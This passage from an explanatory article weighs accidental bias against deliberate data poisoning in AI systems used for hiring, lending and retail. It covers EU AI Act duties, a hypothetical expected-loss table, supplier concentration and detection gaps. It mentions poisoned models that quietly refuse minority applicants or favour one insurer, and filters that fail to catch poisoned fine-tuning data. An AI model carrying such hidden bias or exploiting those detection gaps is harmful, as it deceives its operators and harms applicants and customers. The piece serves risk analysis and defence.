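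Several of those laws now mention AI. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination rules to automated decision systems. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination. New York City requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited for bias within the year before using them. Equality law in the European Union and Britain also prohibits indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact.

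The EU AI Act covers both accidental bias and poisoning in high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 15 requires protection against attacks on AI systems, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

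Article 15 also covers systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data and so reinforce the bias.

For a large company, breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest.

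Under the Act, most developers of high-risk systems therefore cannot ignore poisoning. Still, a bias claim needs only a victim and a skewed result, while a regulator would probably look for missing protection against poisoning only after an inspection or an attack.

### A hypothetical comparison of expected losses

A firm can compare the two risks by multiplying the chance that each will cause a loss in a given year by the size of the loss:

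expected yearly loss = yearly probability × cost to the firm

The three firms in this table are imaginary and all the probabilities are invented. They show how the calculation works, not how common either problem is.

| Hypothetical firm | Accidental bias | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lender that trains on its own records | 10% × $2.5 million = $250,000 | 0.5% × $5 million = $25,000 |
| Shopping site that learns from customer reviews | 1% × $1 million = $10,000 | 20% × $500,000 = $100,000 |
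| Retailer that rents a chatbot | 1% × $500,000 = $5,000 | 0.2% × $500,000 = $1,000 |

The lender's bias cost is the size of the Massachusetts settlement. Its poisoning cost is close to $5.33 million, the average IBM found for data breaches involving AI, according to Joos (2026) in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*. That is probably too high, because a poisoned credit model doesn't have to leak any data. The other costs are invented.

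For the lender, the expected loss from accidental bias is ten times that from poisoning. A poisoning would cost twice as much as a bias case, so the two expected losses would be equal if poisoning were half as likely as bias, at 5 per cent a year. For the shopping site, poisoning has the larger expected loss, because dishonest sellers can write reviews and have a reason to do so.

The choice of survey could reverse the lender's result. If the 1.4 per cent from Grosse and colleagues were a yearly probability, which it is not, the expected loss from poisoning would be $70,000, well below the loss from bias. With IO's 26 per cent, it would be $1.3 million, five times the loss from bias. The common view therefore depends on rejecting IO's figure, and there are good reasons to do so.

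The calculation also treats the two problems as separate, although a poisoned model that refuses minority applicants could lead to the same lawsuit as an accidentally biased one. It counts only the firm's costs. If nobody discovers the bias, the lender may lose nothing while hundreds of people go without loans, and as Yeung suggested, the motive may not matter to them.

### One supplier, many customers

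The strongest reason to worry about poisoning is that many firms depend on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 retailers each have a 0.2 per cent chance of being affected by poisoning in any year. If the attacks are unrelated, about two retailers are affected each year. If all 1,000 rent the same model and the only danger is an attack on its supplier, they are all affected together about once in 500 years. At $500,000 each, that would cost $500 million at once. Each retailer's expected loss is the same in both cases, so a retailer would not see the difference in its own calculation, but it matters a great deal to an insurer or a regulator.

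Customers may pay too little attention to attacks on the AI supply chain. None of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed chose such an attack as its greatest threat. One organisation that rented its AI said it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

Attackers reach AI systems through suppliers, but not necessarily by poisoning training data. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports IBM's finding that supply chain compromises caused 30 per cent of AI security incidents, the largest share. These included compromised apps, plug-ins and the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Joos also reports that the problem rarely starts with the model. An attacker who can steal customer data through a plug-in does not need to spend months influencing what a model learns.

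Accidental bias also spreads through suppliers. If Workday's software disadvantaged older applicants, the same fault could affect people who applied to many employers. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was also used for patients in more than one place. Relying on a few suppliers makes both poisoning and accidental bias larger problems, but only accidental bias has well-documented cases of harm at that scale.

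### How much goes unnoticed

Poor detection could hide many poisonings. In Kumar and colleagues' interviews, 22 of the 25 organisations that answered the question lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. IBM (2025) found that 13 per cent of organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that another 8 per cent didn't know whether they had.

The figure for breaches rose to more than 20 per cent in IBM's next report (2026). These percentages do not apply to all businesses. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* states that the 602 organisations in the 2026 research had all experienced a data breach. The breaches also did not necessarily involve training data. In the 2025 report, 60 per cent of AI-related security incidents led to compromised data and 31 per cent disrupted operations.

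The World Economic Forum found that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools rose from 37 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent in 2026. Such a process may cover passwords and access rights but not test whether anyone has tampered with the training data. Managers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether their firms can stop poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that 86 per cent of the managers in IO's survey felt prepared for it. In recent trials, however, most methods of filtering poisoned fine-tuning data failed.

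In the hypothetical comparison, the lender's two expected losses would be equal only if nine out of ten costly poisonings went undetected. That is possible for a subtle attack. But if a poisoning makes a lender approve bad loans, the lender eventually sees the unpaid debts, even if it never finds the cause.

Accidental bias can stay hidden for just as long. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and produced wrong results for more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. Many lost hours of care even though their health had not changed. Despite their complaints, neither the state agency nor the software company found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm.

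A bank that rents a credit model usually can't inspect the training data, but it can compare the model's decisions across groups of applicants. It would find it much harder to notice that its chatbot slightly favours one insurance company.
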